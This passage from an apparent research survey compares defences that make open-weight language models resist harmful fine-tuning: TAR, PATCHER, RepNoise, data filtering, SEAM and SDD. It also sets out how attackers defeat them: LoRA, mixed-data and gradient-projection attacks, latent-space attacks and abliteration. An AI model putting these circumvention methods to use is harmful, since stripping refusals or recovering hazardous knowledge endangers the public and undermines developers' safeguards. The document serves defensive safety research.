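The classifier results depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most tests used momentum, which applies the same learning rate to every weight. With Adam and Adadelta, which adapt the rate for each weight, accuracy began to rise late in the run. When Deng and colleagues continued for another 30 epochs, accuracy reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta. Both results were better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the unprotected model. They point out that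 the attacker needed 40 to 50 epochs, about ten times as many as training from scratch takes.

SOPHON therefore only slows training, at least against a persistent attacker. The simulated attacks also used Adam, so the defence failed against an optimiser it had trained on, because the real attack lasted about 12,500 steps instead of 50. The attacker could also easily train from scratch instead, since that took only a few epochs. Nobody planning to misuse a large language model could do the same, so a defence that slows fine-tuning would have to slow it far more before the attacker abandoned the downloaded model.

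### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, moved to an eight-billion-weight language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They published their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), at ICLR 2025 after correcting some of the original results. The older methods did not transfer well. After training with an adapted SOPHON, the model scored 27% on MMLU questions outside biology before any attack, barely above guessing. With their version of MLAC, it scored 49% on the same questions, and its accuracy on hazardous biology after attacks averaged 51%.

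TAR has two phases. In the phase that protects against hazardous knowledge, the developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model to turn its activations for hazardous text into fixed random vectors. This brings accuracy on the WMDP biology questions down to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it again to an average of 61.6%. The second phase is meant to make the safeguard last. It minimises

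λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain),

where E is the average over simulated attacks. The tamper-resistance term L_TR measures how far an attack has undone the safeguard, using a set of hazardous text D_TR. The retain term L_retain protects general capability on ordinary text D_retain:

L_retain = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_start(x)‖².

L_LM is the usual language-model loss, and h is the model's activations on text x. The squared difference keeps these activations close to those of the model at the start of the second phase.

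For biology, each simulated attack changes all the weights over 64 steps. The six variants combine three ways of presenting the text with two learning rates. In one of the three, training starts on ordinary text and switches to hazardous text partway through. Tamirisa and colleagues added it because attacks that used both kinds of text in sequence had broken earlier versions of TAR. The change cut average accuracy on hazardous biology from 58.7% to 29.7% after those attacks, and from 44.9% to 35.2% across all their attacks.

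Running a new 64-step attack for every evaluation of L_TR would take a lot of computation, so TAR calculates the penalty at intervals along a single attack, for example every four steps. Each of these points is treated as the end of an attack of a different length. The first-order approximation supplies the gradient. The attacker's training text and the text for the penalty do not overlap, which discourages the model from merely resisting particular passages. The outer loop runs 750 times.

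### Why entropy worked better than cross-entropy

The choice of L_TR determined whether the defence lasted for the whole attack. An attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous text lowers the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models. An obvious defence, which MLAC uses, is to train the starting weights so that this loss is high after the attack.

When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss extremely high in the first few steps, but the loss then fell quickly and stayed low. The attacker started from a worse point but needed only a few more steps to recover. This happened even though they had capped the loss in this comparison, so the unbounded growth of cross-entropy was not the only problem.

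They then trained the model to have high entropy after the attack. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

−Σ p log p.

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log 128,256, or about 11.76. With the entropy penalty, the simulated attacker's loss eventually stayed high at every step. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss high throughout fine-tuning, not just at the start.

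The difference between the two penalties may explain the result. A model can have a high cross-entropy loss because it is confident in a wrong token, which a few updates may be enough to correct. High entropy requires the model to keep its probability spread across all the tokens, even after the attacker has trained it. Deng and colleagues had already used a similar loss for classifiers, which favours equal probabilities, but mainly to stop training from diverging. The explanation for language models remains a conjecture, because the evidence consists of observed loss curves.

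The protection can also hold against attacks longer than those simulated in training. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the TAR model's loss never fell below 7, and its entropy stayed near the maximum for roughly the first 200 steps. The same attack on a model with a different unlearning defence recovered the hazardous knowledge in fewer than 20 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer simulations kept the attacker's loss high for longer.

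### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biology model in 26 ways, and the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24. Most attacks fine-tuned the model on hazardous text. The attacks differed in data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, but all lasted 500 steps. The researchers ran each attack three times and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, where random guessing scores 25%. RMU is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with those questions.

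| Hazardous field | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The result for biology is the strongest, because the undefended model had the most knowledge there and so the most to recover. The resistance also somewhat reduced general capability.

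However, an average over 26 attacks can overstate TAR's protection, because an attacker needs only one to succeed. TAR resisted LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates less consistently than it resisted the other attacks. The attacks simulated in training all changed the full set of weights, and only two of the 26 test attacks used LoRA. An attacker with little computing power would probably try LoRA first.

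Tamirisa and colleagues corrected two problems that affect how their results should be judged. The ordinary text they had used to preserve capability contained hazardous material, which had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts, so they cleaned the data and trained new models. A software library had also been overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks presented examples in orders that the defence had already met during training. After they fixed this, protection remained consistent for 500 steps but varied between runs at 1,000. Hossain and colleagues report that outside tests of defences against tampering have generally found resistance to no more than several hundred steps, even where the original papers claimed thousands.

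The results for refusal were much weaker. In this version, L_TR was low if the model still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer after the simulated attack. The test attacks fine-tuned the model for ten passes through 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Afterwards, requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the original Llama model. Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against TAR and 14.7% against the original. TAR therefore gave little protection against fine-tuning and made the model more vulnerable to harmful prompts alone.

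The gap between the two versions may reflect how much each requires of the model. The biology version has to stop the model from using a body of specialised knowledge, and the maximum-entropy target is a clear way to do that. A refusal model must still understand harmful requests and write fluent answers to ordinary ones, so an attacker can still use all the abilities needed for compliance.

### Simulating longer attacks

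If longer simulations give longer protection, a developer could simply simulate more steps. TAR makes this expensive because every update of the starting weights requires a fresh attack, and the 64-step version already took eight high-end graphics processors. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs a long simulated attack once, records the total change in the weights as an attack vector δ, and reuses δ for k updates. Each update lowers

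α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L is the loss on safe answers and α sets how much weight the attacked model receives. The developer is training the model to stay safe after someone adds δ to its weights, so PATCHER is also a blocking defence.

The paper analyses how far the gradient that PATCHER uses can be from the exact one. If the simulated attack lasts T_train steps and the real one T_test, the relative error is at most about

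η(M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)),

where M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Simulating more steps shrinks the second part. Reusing δ adds only a term in η², which is small if η is small and k is moderate. But the first part grows with the length of the real attack even when the simulation is equally long. The proof also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation, which a developer has no way to ensure.

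PATCHER's protection depended heavily on the data used in the attack. After fine-tuning on harmful examples from BeaverTails, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with PATCHER complied with 18.2% of the requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts. A model with ordinary supervised training complied with 56.0%, and one with TAR with 91.2%. After fine-tuning on the 541-conversation dataset that Tamirisa and colleagues had used, the figures were 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for ordinary training. The reductions of 53% to 68% in the paper's abstract come from the BeaverTails attack, so they overstate the protection against an attacker who chooses other data.

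### Damage without coupling

TAR comes closest to coupling, though by accident. Its retain term applies only to the weights at release, and nothing else in the objective concerns the attacked model's general capability. Tamirisa and colleagues found that where TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, accuracy on ordinary subjects was also low, whereas with many of the other defences accuracy on ordinary subjects stayed high. They consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model's abilities after tampering as the attacker's problem.

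By the earlier definition of coupling, the safeguard still held by blocking, because the attacker did not obtain a model with the hazardous knowledge. The damage makes the low scores harder to interpret, though. A model that has forgotten ordinary subjects may fail hazardous questions because it can no longer answer questions in general, and further training on ordinary text might restore both its general ability and its hazardous knowledge. The attacks that combined hazardous and ordinary text partly test this, and TAR's score of 29.7% after them is encouraging. But they lasted only 500 steps, and TAR's training had included a version of them.

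The damage could also affect people with no harmful intent. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a model could end up performing poorly at everything if someone's training data happened to include material from the hazardous field. Fine-tuning on data without such material worked. Two passes through economics texts raised the biology-protected model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

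## Removing harmful knowledge: representation noising and filtered training data

Developers cannot simulate every attack in advance, but they can try to leave less harmful knowledge in a model for attackers to recover. Representation noising damages a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, while data filtering keeps hazardous text out of the training data.

### Representation noising

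Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, began from evidence that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model and only teaches it to avoid using that knowledge. Fine-tuning is less likely to get from the released weights to harmful ones if the loss on harmful text starts high and the path from there is difficult. They argue that both conditions follow if the model's activations on harmful text carry as little information about that text as possible. Their proof drops several terms from the theory it borrows, including one that they concede might play a major role, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

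The method, RepNoise, minimises

L_stability + β · L_noise − α · log(L_ascent).

L_ascent is the model's loss on harmful answers. The minus sign means that training raises this loss, making the model worse at predicting harmful text, and the logarithm keeps the term from dominating the others. L_stability is the loss on harmless text, here safe answers to the same harmful questions. Keeping it low preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random noise. If those activations look like random draws whatever the text, later layers cannot use them to predict the next word.

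Calculating L_noise requires comparing the distribution of the activations with that of the noise, but the developer has only samples of the activations. Rosati and colleagues therefore use maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples directly. It gives every pair of points a similarity score, near one for close neighbours and near zero for distant points. It adds the average similarity among the activations to the average among the noise samples, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups follow the same distribution, points are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is about zero. If the activations cluster away from the noise, the result is larger, and gradient descent can lower it.

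RepNoise applies the noise term to the activations of every layer. It also computes the ascent term at every layer, by feeding that layer's activations directly into the part of the model that predicts tokens. Raising the loss only at the model's final output mostly changes the last layers, and the earlier ones still process harmful text as before, so an attacker has little to rebuild. Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat by freezing parts of the model while they applied the defence. The defence failed completely with the first ten layers frozen, but worked about as well as usual with layers 20 to 31 frozen.

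The training data consisted of 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. The ascent and noise terms skip the question, since the model has to understand a harmful request to refuse it.

Rosati and colleagues attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. A classifier then scored its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Extra safety training gave no protection, with scores of about 0.75. RepNoise lowered the MMLU score only from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless text-to-data tasks as well as the original. But it became more cautious, fully answering 71% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 88%.

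The main attacks used the same examples as the defence, but the defence also resisted categories of harm it had not been trained on. When Rosati and colleagues left out whole categories, such as violence or crime, from the defence's training data and attacked with those, the score never exceeded 0.14. All of these examples still came from BeaverTails, however. An attack with 100 questions from HEX-PHI, another collection of harmful questions, reached a score of 0.74, compared with 0.06 for an attack of the same size using BeaverTails questions. Adding other HEX-PHI questions to the defence fixed the problem, but a developer would have to guess what kind of data an attacker will use. An attack with 10,000 BeaverTails examples and a higher learning rate also defeated the defence.

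### How fragile the method is

RepNoise works only within a narrow range of settings. The following scores come from one attack, which used 10,000 examples at the highest of the three learning rates. Each model attacked differs from the published one in one respect.

| Change to the defence | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| None (published settings) | 0.12 |
| Defence learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
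| Two passes through the defence data, not one | 0.78 |
| β raised from 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.38 |
| β lowered from 0.001 to 0.0001 | 0.75 |
| Different random seed (two tried) | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| 2,500 defence examples, not 10,000 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 defence examples, not 10,000 | 0.73 |

The undefended model scored 0.73 under this attack, so most of these changes removed the protection entirely. The failures caused by changing the seed matter most, because a seed only sets the random choices made during training and isn't part of the defence's design. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues describe one of the two failing seeds as more resistant than the published one, which contradicts their own table. They suggest that the method is unstable because it adds noise to a very large set of numbers at every layer, and that compressing the activations first might help. A larger defence dataset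 helped, and 2,500 examples were enough for the model to withstand the weaker attacks.

It is also doubtful that RepNoise removes information about harm. Rosati and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that tell harmful from harmless text using the model's activations. With the published settings, the probes were on average only 0.003 less accurate than on the original model, a difference that could be chance. An earlier version with β set to 4 clearly reduced their accuracy, but that setting scored 0.65 in the sensitivity tests, so the version that removed more information seems to have resisted fine-tuning less. Probes are imperfect evidence, since recognising harmful text is different from knowing how to write it, but these results fit better with RepNoise making the weights a poor starting point for fine-tuning than with it erasing information.

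On several smaller Qwen models, harmfulness scores were often very low because the model could no longer write coherently. After 500 steps of an attack, one model answered a question about stealing corn with a garbled sentence that repeated the word "corn". A 13-billion-weight Llama model stayed fluent and kept refusing under a similar attack. The same method can therefore block harmful fine-tuning in one model and degrade another, although the evidence for the degradation is a handful of sample answers. O'Brien and colleagues count RepNoise among the defences that, like TAR, have failed within several hundred steps in outside tests.

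### Filtering the training text

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to stop the model from learning the material. The reason to start in pretraining, according to Casper and colleagues, is that models acquire most of their core knowledge then, and it is hard to remove afterwards.

The filtering pipeline has two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents that the makers of WMDP had collected as a proxy for dangerous biology, and a simple text search looked for those terms in every pretraining document. Documents with two or more of the terms went on to the second stage, and the other 92% or so stayed in the training set without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged whether the text was about the hazardous subject or only shared its vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1%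 of the computation used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialist material. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word search, which was 8.4% of the general text and 9.4% of the later text. The weak filter treated the general text the same way but used the classifier on the later text, so it removed only 5% of that. The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little, and they found no drop in the models' unrelated abilities.

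O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 proxy documents themselves, in two passes totalling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. By their estimate, the filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times better than models with circuit breaking, the strongest defence applied after training in their comparison. They found no earlier study that had attacked a language model of a billion or more weights with as many steps or as much text.

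The test is limited because the models were weak to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues used a training run only large enough to bring the unfiltered model to 50% on the WMDP biology questions, whereas the undefended Llama model in the TAR experiments scored 70.5%. They also averaged the results of the four attacks, though a real attacker would keep the best one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance and estimate the computing cost at about $50 for one run. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, but O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be the real obstacle.

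### Where filtering was weaker

Unlike fine-tuning, a latent-space attack leaves the model's weights unchanged and disturbs its activations while it runs. O'Brien and colleagues optimised such disturbances on 32 questions and tested them on others. The attacks worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the answer options appeared together, but not when the model had to rate each answer separately. A disturbance learned from 32 questions can hardly teach much biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the model's general skill at guessing among options, which would make the weakness partly a flaw of the test.

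Information in the prompt is a more serious problem for filtering. In one test, another AI model wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them with and without the abstract. They did well when the abstract was in the prompt. An attacker could supply the missing text through a search tool, although someone who can find the right document may gain little from having a model read it.

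Circuit breaking covers this gap because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with circuit breaking, filtered or not, often failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to filtered models also made them more resistant to latent-space attacks and to prompts containing 16 solved examples. Filtering protects against long fine-tuning runs, which quickly undo circuit breaking. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then put the information in the prompt.

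O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching false biology in place of the missing facts. They had an AI model rewrite the proxy documents with errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the later training text. This seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the true material, but it often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

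### Hidden and absent knowledge

Almost any training may reconnect knowledge that is only hidden in a model, as fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did in O'Brien and colleagues' models with circuit breaking. If the knowledge is absent, an attacker has to supply it, so the effort required depends on how much the model must learn and whether the text is available.

In practice, filtered models fall somewhere between the two. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models of up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The filter removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. The study then measured how many tokens of medical articles an attacker had to train a filtered model on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, 100,000 tokens were enough, roughly the text of one novel. That is too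 little text to learn medicine from, so the filtered model must have picked up most of what it needed from the remaining pretraining text.

Such leaks are hard to prevent, because hazardous material turns up in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could produce some French although its training data contained French only in scattered phrases within English text. They therefore filter individual tokens. During training they ignore the model's errors on medical tokens, and in one variant they also replace those tokens with a blank marker. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents.

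A large gap in pretraining does not necessarily make fine-tuning require a lot of data, though. Glarou and Jaggi compared four defences by how many million medical tokens the attacker needed. They applied RMU, the unlearning method, to a model already trained on filtered data. The last column shows their own method, which adds a suppression step every 50 steps of pretraining. That step raises the loss on a sample of the removed documents, much as the ascent term in RepNoise does.

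| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering plus RMU | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression during pretraining, the largest model needed about 20 times as much retraining to recover the removed knowledge as it did with filtering alone. Its loss on general text barely changed, but it got worse at biology, the nearest harmless subject. Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. The measure may also make recovery look easier than it is, because a model can learn the style of medical articles before it learns the facts in them. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after the attacker had used about eight times as many tokens. This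 helps explain why O'Brien and colleagues, who tested specialised facts, found much greater resistance than Glarou and Jaggi did.

Filtering training data gives little protection when the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins than unfiltered ones, and the gap grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences closed the gap for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, which had three billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. In a model with 650 million weights, the fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions for other proteins, but by less than a tenth of the viral gap it closed. Someone can therefore restore the missing knowledge and keep nearly all of the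 model's other abilities.

In protein models, training on related data can also partly make up for what was filtered out. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations using only non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved too. On tests with no sequences related to the training data, this closed a third of its original gap to the unfiltered model. Still, an unfiltered model given the same training stayed well ahead, so the non-viral proteins could not fully replace the viral data.

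### Why absence cannot produce a disposition

Filtering works for knowledge because a model that lacks the dangerous facts is already safe in that respect. A disposition such as refusal has to be added, because a model that nobody has trained to refuse will usually try to answer. Further training can then weaken that disposition. Leaving harmful requests out of the pretraining text does not change this. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could not supply hazardous biology from memory, but they readily used it when it was in the prompt.

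Honesty has the same problem. A model that can write that a bridge is safe can also write that it is unsafe, whichever is true, so no filter could remove the ability to lie without removing the ability to make statements. Honesty depends on which statement the model tends to choose, and an attacker can change that tendency by training it on examples that contain no new facts.

Experiments with toxic language support the same conclusion. Two research groups filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data, and both found that after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one group's models by fine-tuning and found that filtering gave no consistent protection. Both groups had suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues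 think this is true of tendencies, which require no precise knowledge, but not of scientific facts that appear in only a small share of documents.

Missing knowledge need not prevent a model from learning to refuse. Rathi and Radford worried that a model trained without medical text might not recognise medical questions and so fail to refuse them, but refusal training generalised better in their token-filtered models than in the unfiltered one. A developer can therefore both filter out dangerous facts and train refusal, but the refusal remains as easy to remove as before unless removing it also damages something the attacker wants to keep.

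## Models built to lose capability when harmfully fine-tuned

The self-degrading defences SEAM, SDD and CTRAP are designed to make ordinary harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general capability. Token Buncher adapts the idea to attackers who use reinforcement learning.

### Opposed gradients

SEAM (Wang et al., ICLR 2026) controls the angle between two gradients. The first, g_h, is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and an attacker moves the weights against it. The second, g_c, is the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks, and moving the weights along it hurts the model's general abilities. A small weight change alters a loss by roughly the dot product of the change and that loss's gradient, so the angle between g_h and g_c determines whether a small attack step helps or harms performance on ordinary tasks.

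Suppose that g_h has length 2, g_c has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, which corresponds to 120 degrees. Their dot product is 2 × 1 × (−0.5) = −1. An attacker who takes one step down the harmful loss with a small learning rate h changes the weights by −h·g_h, and the losses change by about

harmful loss: −h (g_h · g_h) = −4h,

ordinary loss: −h (g_h · g_c) = +h.

For every four units the model improves on harmful answers, it gets one unit worse on ordinary tasks. If the gradients were at right angles, the same step would not change the loss on ordinary tasks.

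SEAM pushes the cosine towards −1. Its full loss is

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_h, g_c),

and Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01. L_unlearn raises the loss on harmful answers at every layer, much as RepNoise does. This lengthens the attack, because the attacker starts further from a harmful model and every extra step does more damage. L_refuse is low when the model answers harmful questions with refusals, which the researchers collected from OpenAI's GPT-4o. SEAM has no separate loss on ordinary examples, although Zloczower and colleagues include one in the template they use to describe it. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal loss preserved general performance better, and without it the model scored close to random guessing.

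To lower the cosine by gradient descent, the developer needs to know how g_h and g_c themselves change as the weights move. The full matrix of second derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. But the calculation only uses this matrix, H, multiplied by a particular vector v, and the developer can estimate that product from two ordinary gradients:

H v ≈ [g_h(θ + εv) − g_h(θ)] / ε.

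Here v is the part of g_c's direction perpendicular to g_h, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. The developer moves the weights slightly along v, measures how much the gradient changes, then repeats this with g_h and g_c swapped. Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. If ε is too small, however, the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses precision. A value of 0.001 worked, but 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the collapse.

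### What happened to SEAM models under attack

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to Llama-2-7b-chat for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary ones. They then attacked the model with 1,000 other BeaverTails examples for 250 steps at five learning rates, repeating each attack with 20 random seeds. The table shows the average harmfulness score from a classifier and general capability, measured as the average score on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Before the attack, capability was about 51% with or without SEAM.

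| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Harmfulness is near zero in the last two rows because the model could no longer write. In the researchers' sample answers, it produced strings of common words and punctuation at a learning rate of 0.0001, but still refused in fluent English at 0.00005. The gradient term causes the collapse, since capability survived the attacks when Wang and colleagues left that term out. When they set β to a hundredth of its usual value, the attack at 0.0001 produced a model with 67.5% harmfulness and 47.3% capability.

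In the paper, a model counts as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its capability exceeds 30%, which sets a low bar for the attacker. None of the fine-tuning attacks in the main comparison on Llama-2 met both conditions, including attacks with other optimisers, ten times as much data, or LoRA, but three results elsewhere in the paper did. When the defence was trained on only seven of BeaverTails' 14 categories and the attack used the others, the weakest attack gave 11.7% harmfulness with capability almost intact at 49.7%. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B reached 12.6% and 17.5% harmfulness, with capability at 35.5% and 40.4%. These breaches are small, since undefended versions of the two Llama-3 models reached about 77% harmfulness under the same attacks. However, they show that the main result doesn't carry over fully to other models or kinds of harm.

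SEAM also sometimes blocked attacks without coupling. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data, capability stayed around 51% even with 20% harmful data, and harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% in the undefended model. LoRA attacks left capability at 44% to 49% and harmfulness below 9%. Because these attacks failed, it is unknown whether a more persistent attacker would have made the model lose its capability. The only clear example of coupling as defined earlier, with a harmful model that had lost its abilities, came from Qwen2.5-3b, where one attack raised harmfulness to 52.5% but cut capability from 59.3% to 25.7%.

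### Directions that avoid the trap

Opposed gradients have a weakness because, unless they are exactly opposed, some direction lowers both the harmful loss and the ordinary loss. Let s be the cosine between g_h and g_c, and suppose the attacker changes the weights by −t(ĝ_h + ĝ_c) for a small t > 0, where hats mark gradients scaled to length one. The harmful loss then falls by about t · |g_h| · (1 + s), and the ordinary loss by about t · |g_c| · (1 + s). Both amounts are positive unless s = −1.

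In the worked example, the sum of the scaled gradients also has length one. A step of length 2h, the same as the attacker's original step, lowers the harmful loss by about 2h, half as much as before, but it also lowers the ordinary loss by about h, so the model improves on ordinary tasks.

An attacker can find such directions by training on both kinds of data. If λ is the weight on the ordinary data, a step along −(g_h + λg_c) lowers the harmful loss by h(4 − λ) and the ordinary loss by h(λ − 1), so any λ between 1 and 4 lowers both. The attacker can also remove the part of g_h that lies along g_c, the same projection that Sun and colleagues used to protect capability during safety training. In the example, this lowers the harmful loss by 3h and leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. The projected step keeps a share 1 − s² of the original progress on the harmful loss, where s is the cosine.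 That share is 75% at a cosine of −0.5, 19% at −0.9 and 2% at −0.99, so pushing the cosine close to −1 would slow this attack considerably but not prevent it.

Wang and colleagues tested something close to the mixed-data attack by adding a loss on ordinary examples to the attacker's objective. With a weight of zero on this loss, harmfulness after the attack was 3.1% and capability was 42.7%. At the highest weight they tried, 0.2, harmfulness was 9.4% and capability was 44.6%. They conclude that SEAM is robust to this attack, and harmfulness did stay far below the undefended model's 65.7%. But both scores moved in the attacker's favour, and in the worked example a weight of 0.2 is far too small, because the ordinary loss would still rise by 0.8h. The right weight for the real model can't be taken from that example, since it depends on the lengths of the actual gradients, but an attacker would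 obviously try weights of 1 or more.

The geometric argument is also limited because it describes only one small step, after which both gradients change. Many such steps might produce a harmful and capable model, or progress might stall.

Their other adaptive attacks on the Llama-2 model mostly failed:

- Random noise added to the attacker's gradients made little difference. This says little about the geometric weakness, because a random direction among billions is nearly perpendicular to both gradients.
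- An attacker who tried to undo the defence, by adding a term that pushes the cosine back up, got at most 8.2% harmfulness, and capability had by then fallen to 35.5%.
- Freezing layers 10 to 20 reduced the damage to capability, but harmfulness stayed below 7%.
- Very low learning rates with more steps came close to the threshold. One run of 12,500 steps ended with 9.9% harmfulness and 39.2% capability. After 50,000 steps the model had collapsed.

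Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 epochs, using about 50 times as much compute as the attack. Capability rose from 24.5% to no more than 25.8%, whether the examples were ordinary, harmful or an even mix. This is good evidence that full collapse does more than disconnect a model's abilities. But a sensible attacker would stop the attack earlier and try to repair a model that had lost a few points of capability.

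Abliteration, which deletes the refusal direction from the weights, succeeded on 98% of requests against SEAM, compared with 99% against the undefended model. The edit doesn't descend the harmful loss, so the opposed gradients have no effect on it. Further training on 500 varied and detailed refusals reduced the success rate to 36%, but that protection comes from the extra refusals rather than the coupling.

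Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM needs a set of ordinary data for harmful training to work against, and that better choices than theirs may exist. They leave the most important attacks, which pursue a specific harmful task while preserving capability, for future work. They also lacked the computing power to test very large models, and the largest they used has eight billion weights.

### Fluent answers to the wrong question

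Self-degraded defence (SDD) uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it needs no gradients of gradients. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, built the training data by pairing 8,000 harmful questions with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, they paired a question about cyberbullying with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They matched questions and answers at random, then used a text-similarity model to find and replace any answer that was too close to its question. A developer can apply SDD after pretraining or after safety training.

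Harmful fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer, which must lower the probability of whatever the model would have written instead. A normal model would have refused, so the attack weakens its refusals. An SDD model would have written fluent, useful prose, so the attack should weaken its ability to write such prose. This argument is incomplete, because the attack makes a Rowling biography less likely as a reply to a question about cyberbullying but doesn't necessarily make it less likely as a reply to a question about Rowling. Using a simplified model of features and labels, Chen and colleagues prove only that some settings exist in which harmful fine-tuning reduces general capability.

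Their experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat support the idea up to a point. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers to harmful questions that got the worst possible harm score. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it was 80.0% for the undefended model and 0% for the SDD model, though a rate of 0% doesn't rule out less extreme harmful answers. The SDD model's average harm score fell from 2.14 to 1.57 during the attack, while the undefended model's rose from 1.06 to 4.54. The protection was weaker on the version of Llama-2 without safety training, where the rate rose from 15.1% to 18.1% with SDD and from 26.7% to 43.3% without it.

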